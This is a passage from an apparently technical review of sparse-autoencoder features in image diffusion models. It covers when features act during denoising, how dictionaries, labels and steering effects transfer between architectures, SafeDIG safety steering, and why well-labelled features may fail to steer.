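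As a control, the team used the second prompt from the start, so the whole change was present at the first step. ReSAE placed 260 of the 290 changes at the first transition. A method that always chose the first transition would get all 290 right, so the control is useful only together with the results for later switches.

The test is strong evidence that ReSAE's features can record when new content enters the activations, and a similar test on a diffusion transformer also favoured ReSAE. But the team changed the prompt rather than the features, so the test doesn't show that the generator uses those features at that time. A classifier also couldn't identify the kind of edit from five features. In a separate steering test at equal LPIPS distances, ReSAE performed about as well as most other dictionaries, and its lead over steering without a dictionary was within the margin of error.

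### Separating timing from spread

A large effect is poor evidence that a feature acts early, as the prompt-switch test shows. The new prompt describes the same content whenever the switch occurs, but an earlier switch leaves more steps for the picture to change. In the tenth of pictures that changed most, the LPIPS distance within the object was at least 0.63 for the earliest switch, and at least 0.40, 0.15 and 0.04 for the later ones.

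The same thing can happen when an experimenter adds a feature. Suppose that adding the feature has the same immediate effect at every step, and that each later step enlarges the resulting change by 5%. With 50 steps, a change made at step 5 grows by a factor of 1.05^45, or about 9, while one made at step 45 grows by a factor of 1.05^5, or about 1.3. Adding the feature at step 5 therefore has about seven times the final effect, even though its immediate effect is the same at both steps.

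An experiment could separate the two explanations as follows:

1. Divide denoising into windows with equal numbers of steps.
2. In each window, steer with randomly chosen live features from the same block. Adjust the strength until these controls change the finished picture by the same average LPIPS distance in every window.
3. Steer with the feature under test at the strength found for each window, and compare its effect on the labelled property with that of the controls.
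4. Also compare the network's clean-image estimates with and without the push at the same step, before any later step can enlarge the difference.

The controls measure how far the effect of any such push spreads. The numbers in this invented example for a cartoon feature are gains in CLIP similarity to "cartoon".

| Window | Cartoon feature | Controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
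| Middle | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| Late | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

Here general disturbance causes almost all of the early gain, while the feature has a specific effect in the middle and late windows. A layout feature tested the same way should show its largest difference early. If both features peaked in the same window, the result would probably reflect the generator's general sensitivity at that time.

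Both measurements have limits. A late push may have to be so strong to match the others that it produces activations the network never reaches on its own. In that case, the experimenter should report that the comparison failed, not that the feature is inactive. Early clean-image estimates are blurred, so they may show that an object has moved but reveal little about style.

To test when the generator relies on a feature, an experimenter can remove it from one window of denoising steps at a time, using prompts that call for the feature's concept. Tiger stripes, for example, might survive each removal and disappear only when the feature is removed from all the steps. The generator could then use the feature in any of several windows, and the feature would have no single time at which it acts.

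## Whether results carry over between architectures and to few-step generators

Much of the evidence about features comes from generators that make an image in one step. Surkov and colleagues trained their main dictionaries on one-step SDXL Turbo, and Xu and colleagues trained theirs on two one-step diffusion transformers. The dictionary, the labels and the causal effects may each fail to carry over to a generator that takes more steps or has a different architecture. A dictionary carries over if it still reconstructs the activations well, a label if the feature still responds to the same content, and a causal effect if adding the feature's decoder direction still produces that content.

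A dictionary can still reconstruct activations well when its labels and effects no longer hold. Suppose a second network makes the same pictures as the one in the introduction's toy example but stores the third entry of every activation with the opposite sign, and its later layers compensate for the change. The activation (2, 1.88, 2.34) becomes (2, 1.88, −2.34), and the old encoder gives it different scores.

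| Feature | Score in the first network | Score in the second network |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| B | 3.00 | −0.74 |
| C | 0.10 | 2.91 |
| D | 0.67 | −3.07 |

With k = 2, the encoder now selects A and C instead of A and B. The reconstruction still captures 96% of the activation's squared length. But if B was the feature for tiger texture, its label no longer fits, because C is active on the fur and B isn't. Steering with B also fails, because the direction for tiger texture in the second network is (0, 0.6, −0.8), and adding B's old direction moves the activation slightly away from it. A reconstruction this good is much less likely to happen by chance with 1,280 entries than with three, but good reconstruction alone doesn't show that the labels and steering directions still work.

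### From one step to many

The table sorts the published transfers within a family of models by what each one tested.

| Transfer | Dictionary | Label | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step to four-step SDXL Turbo | Explained variance at each step | No comparison between modes | RIEBench scores |
| SDXL Turbo to SDXL | Explained variance at each step | Not tested | Example pictures |
| One-step FLUX Schnell to four-step Schnell and 25-step Dev | Not reported | Not tested | Example pictures |
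| SANA-Sprint to its slower teacher | Not reported | Not tested | D-Scope benchmark scores |

Surkov and colleagues used different dictionaries to measure reconstruction in SDXL and to show steering. Explained variance, measured on 100 generated pictures, stays high throughout denoising, but they plot it only for the dictionaries with k = 160. The pictures of steering on SDXL come from an earlier set with k = 10, as do GPT-4o's labels, judging by the feature numbers. The k = 10 dictionaries explain between 59% and 74% of the variance in one-step mode, depending on the block, and the paper gives no multi-step figures for them.

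The RIEBench results on four-step SDXL Turbo show that directions learned from one-step pictures can steer four-step generation, regardless of how they are labelled. The paper doesn't report one-step scores on the same prompts, so it's unclear whether steering is less effective with four steps.

The labels have had the least testing. GPT-4o wrote them from pictures generated in one step. The paper doesn't specify how many steps SDXL Turbo took in the sensitivity test, and it reports no such test for SDXL. One could re-score the labels with little new work by repeating the sensitivity test with SDXL, recording whether the labelled feature is active at each step, and comparing the rates with those from one-step SDXL Turbo. A feature might fit its label at the noisiest steps, which most resemble the one-step setting, but respond to something else at later steps.

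There is some reason to expect such differences. Earlier research on multi-step diffusion models found that layout forms first, then content, and finally material and style. Surkov and colleagues see a similar order in SDXL Turbo, but across the blocks of a single pass. In SDXL, a feature's role may depend on both its block and the step, which would fit their observation that features from up.0.1, the style block, start to take effect later in denoising than features from down.2.1.

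Adding the tiger-texture feature equally in both of SDXL's guidance passes produced no tiger texture, so the steering method also had to change. Steering can therefore fail on a new model because the intervention is wrong for that model, even if the feature has kept its meaning.

### A different intervention on FLUX

For FLUX, Surkov and colleagues trained a new SAE on layer 18 of one-step Schnell. The SAE has 12,288 features, takes activations with 3,072 entries, and uses k = 20. They chose this layer because its activations had larger norms than those of other layers, and because exploratory experiments, such as ablating and patching layers, consistently suggested it was influential. They then used the SAE's features in four-step Schnell and 25-step Dev.

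On SDXL, the team adds a feature only at the block whose activations the SAE was trained on. On FLUX, they add it to the output of layer 18 and of every later layer. FLUX.1 has 57 layers, so that is about 40 additions in each denoising step. Every layer adds its output to a running total, so the additions accumulate unless later layers cancel them. With a strength of 1 per layer, the total along the feature's direction could reach about 40 by the end of the network.

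The example pictures show that these repeated additions can produce recognisable changes in a slower model. They don't show that adding the feature at layer 18 alone would be enough, or that the direction means the same thing in the later layers, which this SAE wasn't trained on. A fairer comparison with SDXL would add the feature only at layer 18 and increase the strength until the picture changes by the same LPIPS distance. If the intended content appeared only with repeated additions, the effect would depend on how the later layers respond to the direction.

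### A student's dictionary in its teacher

Xu and colleagues report the table's only scores for steering a model other than the one the dictionary came from. They used the SANA-Sprint dictionaries, the search index and the features already chosen for each query unchanged in the slower SANA teacher, but recalibrated the push to the typical length of the teacher's activations. The table compares averages for 15 dictionaries with contrastive queries. As before, gains are multiplied by 1,000, and the change outside the object is an LPIPS distance.

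| Measurement | SANA-Sprint | SANA teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from a single feature | 30.6 | 28.4 | −7% |
| Gain from the dense reference | 38.8 | 34.8 | −10% |
| Change outside the object, single feature | 0.160 | 0.239 | +49% |
| Change outside the object, dense reference | 0.147 | 0.219 | +49% |

The features produce a smaller gain in the teacher than in the student. They still reach a higher percentage of the dense reference's gain in the teacher (82%, compared with 79% in the student), but only because the reference's gain drops by more.

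The dense reference also helps to explain the extra change outside the object. Xu and colleagues compute this reference separately for each model, so it doesn't depend on the borrowed dictionary. Its side effects still grew by the same 49%, which suggests that the teacher's longer generation process is responsible. The team steers at every denoising step, so a change has more chances to spread when there are more steps.

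The effect of contrastive queries on side effects did not carry over from the teacher to SANA-Sprint. In the teacher, contrastive queries increased the change outside the object for all 15 dictionaries, compared with direct queries. In SANA-Sprint, with the same dictionaries and selected features, they reduced it for 8 of the 15.

All of these results concern causal effects. The search index still consists of image squares that activate each feature in SANA-Sprint, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the same content activates the feature in the teacher. Xu and colleagues also didn't train an SAE on the teacher, so the 82% can't show how much worse a borrowed dictionary works than one trained on the teacher itself.

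### Why shared ancestry makes this easy

A distilled student usually starts as a copy of its teacher, as SDXL Turbo did, so every direction initially has the same meaning in both models. Distillation then changes the weights, but nothing about the process particularly favors moving a concept to entirely different entries. A dictionary trained on the student therefore has a good chance of working in the teacher.

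Networks that start from different random weights have no such common coordinates. One network may represent fur along a direction that another uses for brickwork, even if both draw fur equally well. Often the dictionary can't be applied at all because the activations differ in length. They have 1,280 entries in the SDXL Turbo blocks, 1,152 in SANA-Sprint and 3,072 in FLUX.

SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt have the same width, so Xu and colleagues could run the SANA-Sprint dictionaries on Nitro as a control. If the features steered Nitro almost as well as they steer the SANA teacher, shared ancestry would matter less than this argument suggests. If they failed, the 82% would be little evidence that features transfer to unrelated models.

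Existing results show that advice about training dictionaries may not apply beyond closely related models. The 15 dictionaries rank similarly by steering gain in SANA-Sprint and its teacher, with a rank correlation of about 0.86. The correlation is only about 0.35 between SANA-Sprint and Nitro, which has its own dictionaries trained with the same 15 combinations of SAE type and input treatment. Some of that drop may come from chance differences between training runs.

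### What changes in a diffusion transformer

A U-Net has built-in stages, but every layer of a diffusion transformer works on the same grid, so researchers have to search for the counterpart of a style block such as up.0.1. In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) group possible intervention sites into the text encoder, the layers where text and image tokens first mix, and the later layers closer to texture and final rendering. They then rank the sites with a score before training any SAEs. The constant grid also lets researchers compare activation maps from different layers cell by cell.

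Normalisation also affects steering. In the transformer design of Peebles and Xie, each block standardises its input, then rescales and shifts every entry by amounts that depend on the denoising step and the class label. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use a summary of the prompt instead of the class label. U-Nets also receive the step number, but typically through their convolutional layers. If steering adds 2 to an entry after standardisation, and the block multiplies that entry by 1.5 at an early step and by 0.5 at a late one, the next layer's input changes by 3 early and by 1 late. The same nominal strength could therefore appear to work early and fail late, even if the feature's meaning stayed the same. Measuring strength relative to the typical activation, as Xu and colleagues do, corrects for the length of the activations but not for this rescaling.

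Transformers also differ in how they receive the prompt. PixArt and SANA use cross-attention, much as Stable Diffusion's U-Net does, while in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 a change to the image tokens can also alter the text tokens. The D-Scope benchmark covers only models with cross-attention, so its results are evidence that single features can steer a transformer, but not that they work equally well in models like FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.

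Some differences between studies come from the researchers' choices rather than the architecture. Surkov and colleagues train SAEs on what a block adds to the running total, while Xu and colleagues train them on the running total after a block. Removing a feature from a block's addition leaves any copy from earlier blocks in place, whereas removing it from the running total also removes that copy if it lies along the same direction. A comparison between a U-Net and a transformer should hold this choice constant.

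### Which tests have been repeated on transformers

Researchers have repeated several kinds of test on transformers, nearly always with newly trained dictionaries.

| Kind of test | U-Net | Diffusion transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Scored labels | Surkov and colleagues, SDXL Turbo | Shabalin and colleagues, FLUX |
| Response to labelled content | Surkov and colleagues, all features of one block | Xu and colleagues, one feature |
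| Scored steering | Surkov and colleagues, RIEBench | Xu and colleagues, D-Scope |
| Suppression of styles | SAeUron | Xu and colleagues, ten styles |
| Steering at selected steps | Tinaz and colleagues, scored | Shabalin and colleagues, example pictures |
| Features concentrated in time | Yeung and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Yeung and colleagues, a diffusion transformer |

These results support the claim that the methods carry over, but they don't show that any particular feature does. CLIP scored the labels for SDXL Turbo and Gemini scored those for FLUX, so comparing the scores can't show which network's features are more interpretable.

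Xu and colleagues ran a response test for nudity in SANA-Sprint pictures. They used pictures labelled by people to find the feature most closely associated with nudity, then tested it on 118 pictures from different scenes and types of prompt. The feature's activation separated pictures with and without nudity with an AUC of 0.98. This is strong evidence for one feature they selected for this purpose, but it doesn't show how often an automatically written label would do as well.

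Yeung and colleagues applied ReSAE to a diffusion transformer and report that its features again concentrate at particular times. This is a similarity between the dictionaries. ReSAE has to learn new features and new linear predictions from one step to the next for the transformer, so no labels or causal effects are transferred between the two networks. Huang and colleagues' TIDE also learns its features on transformers. Xu and colleagues report that these features have been useful for safe editing and style transfer, which is evidence of causal effects within that architecture.

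### Freezing the encoder in SafeDIG

Xue and colleagues' method, SafeDIG, aims to reduce unsafe images from FLUX.1 Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. They pair each harmful prompt with a safe one and train an SAE on the difference between the two prompts' activations. To cover a new category of harm, they freeze the encoder and retrain only the decoder on a few examples from that category. In the main test, they start with six categories, including violence and self-harm, and then adapt the SAE to sexual content.

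The transfer is between kinds of harmful content within one generator. The frozen encoder still assigns the same coefficients to the same activation, but retraining the decoder changes the vector that each feature adds. A successful result therefore shows that the old coefficients remain useful with new vectors, but it doesn't test whether the old vectors keep their effects.

SafeDIG also doesn't steer with a single labelled feature. It either moves an activation towards the SAE's reconstruction or pushes it away from the part that comes from harmful features:

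a′ = a − γ (a_harm − a)

Here a_harm is the decoder's output for the harmful features alone, and γ sets the strength. As written, the formula changes the activation even when no harmful feature is active. For example, with a_harm = 0 and γ = 0.5, an entry of 2 becomes 3. The team limits the size of the change, but a fair test of the harmful features would apply the same formula to an equal number of unrelated features.

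The team generated ten pictures per prompt and counted a picture as unsafe if either of two automatic detectors flagged it. Each cell shows the share of pictures that were unsafe, then the share of prompts that produced at least one unsafe picture, across all seven categories.

| Method | FLUX.1 Dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 24.7% / 54.0% | 45.7% / 77.8% |
| SafeDIG | 11.5% / 38.0% | 25.7% / 55.4% |
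| SAeUron, adapted | 21.0% / 57.3% | 39.6% / 84.1% |
| SAFREE | 30.1% / 61.3% | 36.8% / 67.0% |

For the new category, sexual content, SafeDIG reduced the share of unsafe pictures from 16.5% to 8.0% on FLUX and from 29.6% to 16.2% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The proportional reductions are about the same as for all categories together, so the retrained decoder seems to work for the new category.

SAeUron, which Cywiński and Deja developed on a U-Net, carried over less well. It lowered the share of unsafe pictures on both transformers but raised the share of prompts that produced at least one. On FLUX, the prompts that did so averaged 4.6 unsafe pictures out of ten without protection and 3.7 with SAeUron. Xue and colleagues adapted SAeUron themselves as a baseline for their own method, so better tuning might improve its results.

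SAFREE, a protection method that isn't tied to one architecture, made Stable Diffusion 3.5 safer but FLUX less safe, although both models are transformers that process text and image tokens together. A result on one diffusion transformer may therefore not hold on another, even though they differ less from each other than from a U-Net.

### Matching features between unrelated models

Researchers can still test whether two models have features for the same thing when their dictionaries differ. One approach is to add noise to the same finished pictures, run both models on them, and correlate the features' activation maps after resizing them to a common grid. The noise levels have to match, so t = 0.5 in FLUX corresponds to the step where a_t = 0.5 in a model with the older mixture.

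This comparison needs two baselines. Pairing each picture's maps with those of a different picture shows how well features match because of position alone. Training two SAEs on the same model from different random starts shows how well features match when the network is identical. Even those two SAEs can learn different features, so a poor match between SDXL and FLUX wouldn't prove that the generators represent pictures differently.

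Another approach is to train one dictionary on both models. Surkov and colleagues point to crosscoders, a variant of SAEs that learns a shared set of features across several layers, and Xue and colleagues cite work on a "Universal SAE" that aligns concepts across models. A dictionary for two image generators could give each feature one shared coefficient and a separate decoder vector for each model. A feature whose decoder vector is close to zero in one model would belong mainly to the other.

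A match of either kind shows that two features respond to similar pictures, which supports giving both the same label. Their causal effects still have to be tested separately in each generator. If both features add tiger texture to a sofa, and other live features pushed equally hard don't, the label and the causal effect have carried over even though the dictionary has not.

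## Why a well-labelled feature may not steer

Researchers usually report label and steering results as averages over many features, which can hide features that do well on one test and badly on the other. Surkov and colleagues report both results for the same features in their case study of a prompt about a sloth at a barbecue party. For each of the nine most active features in up.0.0, they looked at the images that activate it most, then weakened and strengthened it and checked the picture by eye.

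| Feature | What the activating images show | Expected change in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| 3603 | Party decorations | Yes |
| 5005 | Upper parts of tents | Yes |
| 775 | Buttons on suits | Yes |
| 153 | Lower jaws of animals | Yes |
| 1550 | Collars | Yes |
| 564 | "Bootie" | Yes |
| 2648 | Pavilions | No |
| 1604 | Right part of the image | No |
| 2221 | No description given | No |

Six of the eight features with a description behaved as expected. Even if those eight had been a random sample, there are so few that the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 97%.

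Two described features failed to steer the image. The label "pavilions" implies a visible change, so that feature's failure needs explaining. The feature may be redundant, since the tent feature could draw much the same canopy. The position feature's label doesn't imply any particular change, so its failure is little evidence about whether the label is right.

In mid.0, the mismatch affects almost the whole block. Eight of the nine features had readable activating images, showing subjects such as chests, necks and people in the background, but most interventions had very subtle effects. The team also removed the block's entire contribution and found the effect subtle and hard to describe. We would therefore expect removing one feature to change little, but this doesn't explain why strengthening one did so little. In down.2.1, by contrast, turning features off removed light chains, umbrellas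 and people from the background.

Shabalin and colleagues found that their anime-style feature on FLUX changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". They suggest that a feature may work only within a certain range of similar images, and that features in later layers have little effect unless they relate to what earlier layers have already built.

### Five explanations and their predictions

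| Explanation | What an experimenter should see |
|---|---|
| The decoder direction stands for something other than what the encoder detects | A similar change on every prompt, but not the labelled one |
| The effect needs a fitting prompt or other features | The labelled change on some prompts and not on others |
| Later layers overwrite the change | A difference that is clear just after the edited layer and then shrinks |
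| The label describes only the strongest activations | Weakly activating images that show something else |
| The feature is a by-product that the network doesn't use | No labelled change on any prompt, whether the experimenter adds or removes the feature |

The introduction's toy SAE used the same directions for encoding and decoding, but a trained SAE can use different ones, often for good reason. Suppose that fur adds (1, 0) to a two-entry activation and grass adds (0.6, 0.8). An encoder that used fur's own direction would give grass a score of 0.6. The weights (1, −0.75) avoid this by giving fur a score of 1 and grass a score of 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. The decoder should still add (1, 0) for fur. Steering with the encoder's weights would be a mistake, because adding (1, −0.75) adds 1.56 units of fur and removes 0.94 units of grass. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a study of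 language models, likewise treats the encoder as the part that detects and the decoder as the part that generates.

A difference between the two directions is therefore normal. Steering goes wrong when the decoder direction matches the concept poorly. Training adjusts this direction only to rebuild activations, so if tigers nearly always appear in grass, it may include some grass. Xu and colleagues use a similar distinction to explain why contrastive queries didn't consistently make their edits more local, since the queries choose features by what activates them rather than by what the decoder direction adds.

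The effect of steering can depend on the prompt in two ways. Suppose a later layer produces anime when a total exceeds 5, and that "A cartoon" adds 3 to this total while "A person" adds 0. A steering push of 3 then works only on the cartoon, but a push of 6 works on both. If the layer instead multiplies the push by how cartoon-like the picture already is, and "A person" scores 0, no push will turn the person into anime. Steering "A person" at increasing strengths would help distinguish these cases, as long as the picture stays intact.

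Steering the anime feature worked on "A cartoon", so the feature is probably not an unused by-product. But its label may be too broad. If the feature separates anime from other cartoons rather than from photographs, it should have no effect on "A person", and a label such as "anime as opposed to other cartoon styles" would have predicted this.

Surkov and colleagues also think that up.0.0 features often need suitable features in neighbouring blocks. This could explain why the pictures these features produced from an empty prompt didn't resemble the images that activate them. The same block edited local details well when the context was relevant, and they think RIEBench's paired prompts supply that context. A fitting prompt isn't always necessary, though. Their tiger-texture feature, from another block, up.0.1, worked on a pirate's face.

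Overwriting by later layers is harder to see in the finished picture. Such overwriting could be one reason the team's repeated additions worked on FLUX, though the larger total amount added could also explain that.

Interventions can also show what a label leaves out. Surkov and colleagues describe feature 2314 in up.0.1 as animal hair texture. Weakening it gave less grey hair and strengthening it gave more brown hair, so colour seems to be part of its effect. Someone who checked only for a change in texture might have counted this as a failure.

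### Detecting and producing in language models

The larger studies of how response relates to steering concern language models, so they are evidence about image generators only by analogy. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish features that detect a concept in the text from features that make the model write about it. They sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they used the model's output matrix to find the 20 tokens (words or word fragments) whose scores its decoder direction raises most.

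The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they strongly amplified the feature after the words "In my experience," and looked at the highest-ranked token from the list. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, the output score is the increase in

(1 − r/V) · p

One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary". It had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of about 0.000005. Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as though the preceding word were "primary", rather than write "primary" itself. A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

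An image feature might behave like the "primary" feature. If later layers use a feature active on tuxedos as a sign of a formal occasion, strengthening it could add a bow tie or a chandelier instead of another tuxedo.

Features rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the first half of the network and output scores in the last third, while the layers between scored low on both. This order doesn't carry over directly to SDXL Turbo, where down.2.1 comes before mid.0 but has much stronger effects, possibly because a language model's early layers process existing words, while a one-step image generator starts without a picture in which to detect anything.

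The result also doesn't mean that well-labelled features rarely steer. A feature with an input score of zero may still have a clear pattern of activity, for example if it is active on the words just before "hair". A label such as "about to mention hair" would then describe both its activity and its effect.

Arad and colleagues then used the output score to choose features for AxBench, a steering benchmark in which another model rates whether a text includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. Compared with their own unfiltered runs, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (86%) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (21%). Their claimed two- to threefold improvement is relative to lower scores that AxBench's developers had reported for SAEs. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

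### Interpretability and steering across 90 dictionaries

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with detection scoring, the label test that Shabalin and colleagues adapted for FLUX, and they measured steering with AxBench's ratings. They ranked the SAEs on both measures and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

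The result was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The link was strongest, at 0.54, for SAEs with about 50 active features per token, and there was no clear link for those with several hundred. Most image SAEs described so far are at the sparse end of this range, so by analogy there is some reason to expect a positive link for them too.

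But each data point is a whole dictionary, so a weak link between label quality and steering across dictionaries is compatible with a strong link, or none, among the features within each dictionary. Knowing an SAE's average label quality doesn't help much in predicting whether its "tiger texture" feature steers better than its "sofa" feature.

Wang and colleagues also selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next word. They found a τ of −0.069 between interpretability and the percentage gain in steering score from this selection, and concluded that the link had vanished among the most effective features. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they did not compare interpretability with the final score. An SAE that steers well before selection has less room to improve, so interpretability could be unrelated to the gain and still be related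 to steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen got a more favourable result by changing how they labelled features. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched features to tags using a score that is high only when a feature is active on most posts with the tag and inactive on most others. They then dropped features with a low output score and kept the 50 best matches.

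On several of the sites, the selected features steered about as well as AxBench's reference result for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but less well than prompting. Dropping the output-score filter reduced performance only modestly, so features chosen purely for how they respond often produced what their labels described. Better-worded labels can't fully explain this, because the selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their old, automatically written labels.

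Jørgensen and Hansen used curated features with common topics and tuned the strength for each one, so their result doesn't show how often an ordinary feature would steer. It does suggest that some failures in earlier studies came from poor labels or poorly chosen features. The D-Scope gains suggest the same for images, but this evidence is weaker because of how Xu and colleagues selected strengths.

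### What a failed intervention refutes

A failed intervention may mean that the label was wrong. The decoder direction is the feature's entire contribution to the SAE's reconstruction, so if adding "pavilions" to many suitable pictures never produces a pavilion, it is fair to doubt that the direction represents pavilions. People who publish such labels also often intend them as a guide to editing, and the label has failed for that purpose.

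On another reading, a failure to steer refutes only the claim that the feature is a control. A label written from activating images describes when the feature is active, and no steering result can change that. If the feature is active on pavilions in new pictures and inactive on tents and gazebos, it can detect pavilions even if strengthening it does nothing.

The second reading is safer when an experimenter has tried only one prompt or strength, as in most of the image examples above. But it shouldn't be used to protect every label. Someone who calls a feature "the network's representation of pavilions" is claiming more than a pattern of activity, and repeated failures to steer under good conditions count against that claim.

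### An experiment to separate the readings

An experiment on SDXL Turbo could start with 100 randomly chosen features from up.0.0, with labels written from their activating images.

1. Test each label on new images from the whole range of activations, including near misses. Set aside the features whose labels fail.
2. Write three kinds of prompt for each remaining feature. For an anime feature, these could be "An anime character", "A cartoon" and "A person".
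3. Remove the feature on prompts that ask for its content, and add it on the other two kinds. Choose the strengths on separate starting noises, and run equally large changes with other live features as controls.
4. Repeat the additions with companions, which are the other features active at the same positions in a picture that does show the content.
5. Measure how much of the change remains after each later block, again compared with the controls.
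6. Ask people who haven't seen the label to describe how the edited pictures differ from the originals.

Testing a feature together with its companions is the most direct way to find out whether it needs other features. The numbers in this invented example, for the prompt "A person", are the shares of pictures that people call anime.

| | Without companions | With companions |
|---|---|---|
| Feature not added | 2% | 30% |
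| Feature added | 3% | 75% |

The feature raises the share by 1 percentage point when added alone and by 45 when added to its companion features. If adding an unrelated feature to the same companions leaves the share near 30%, the label was right and the original test lacked the companions needed for the effect.

A failure in step 1 refutes the label, regardless of the steering results. If the label passes but people consistently describe some other change in step 6, the feature needs two labels, one for what activates it and one for what it produces. If the label passes but no intervention has more effect than the control interventions, only the claim that the feature controls the image has failed. The feature may be a by-product, or the network may have another way to produce the same content.

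A much smaller test for redundancy would help with the pavilion feature. The experimenter could weaken the pavilion and tent features together, then compare the result with weakening each of them alongside an unrelated feature.
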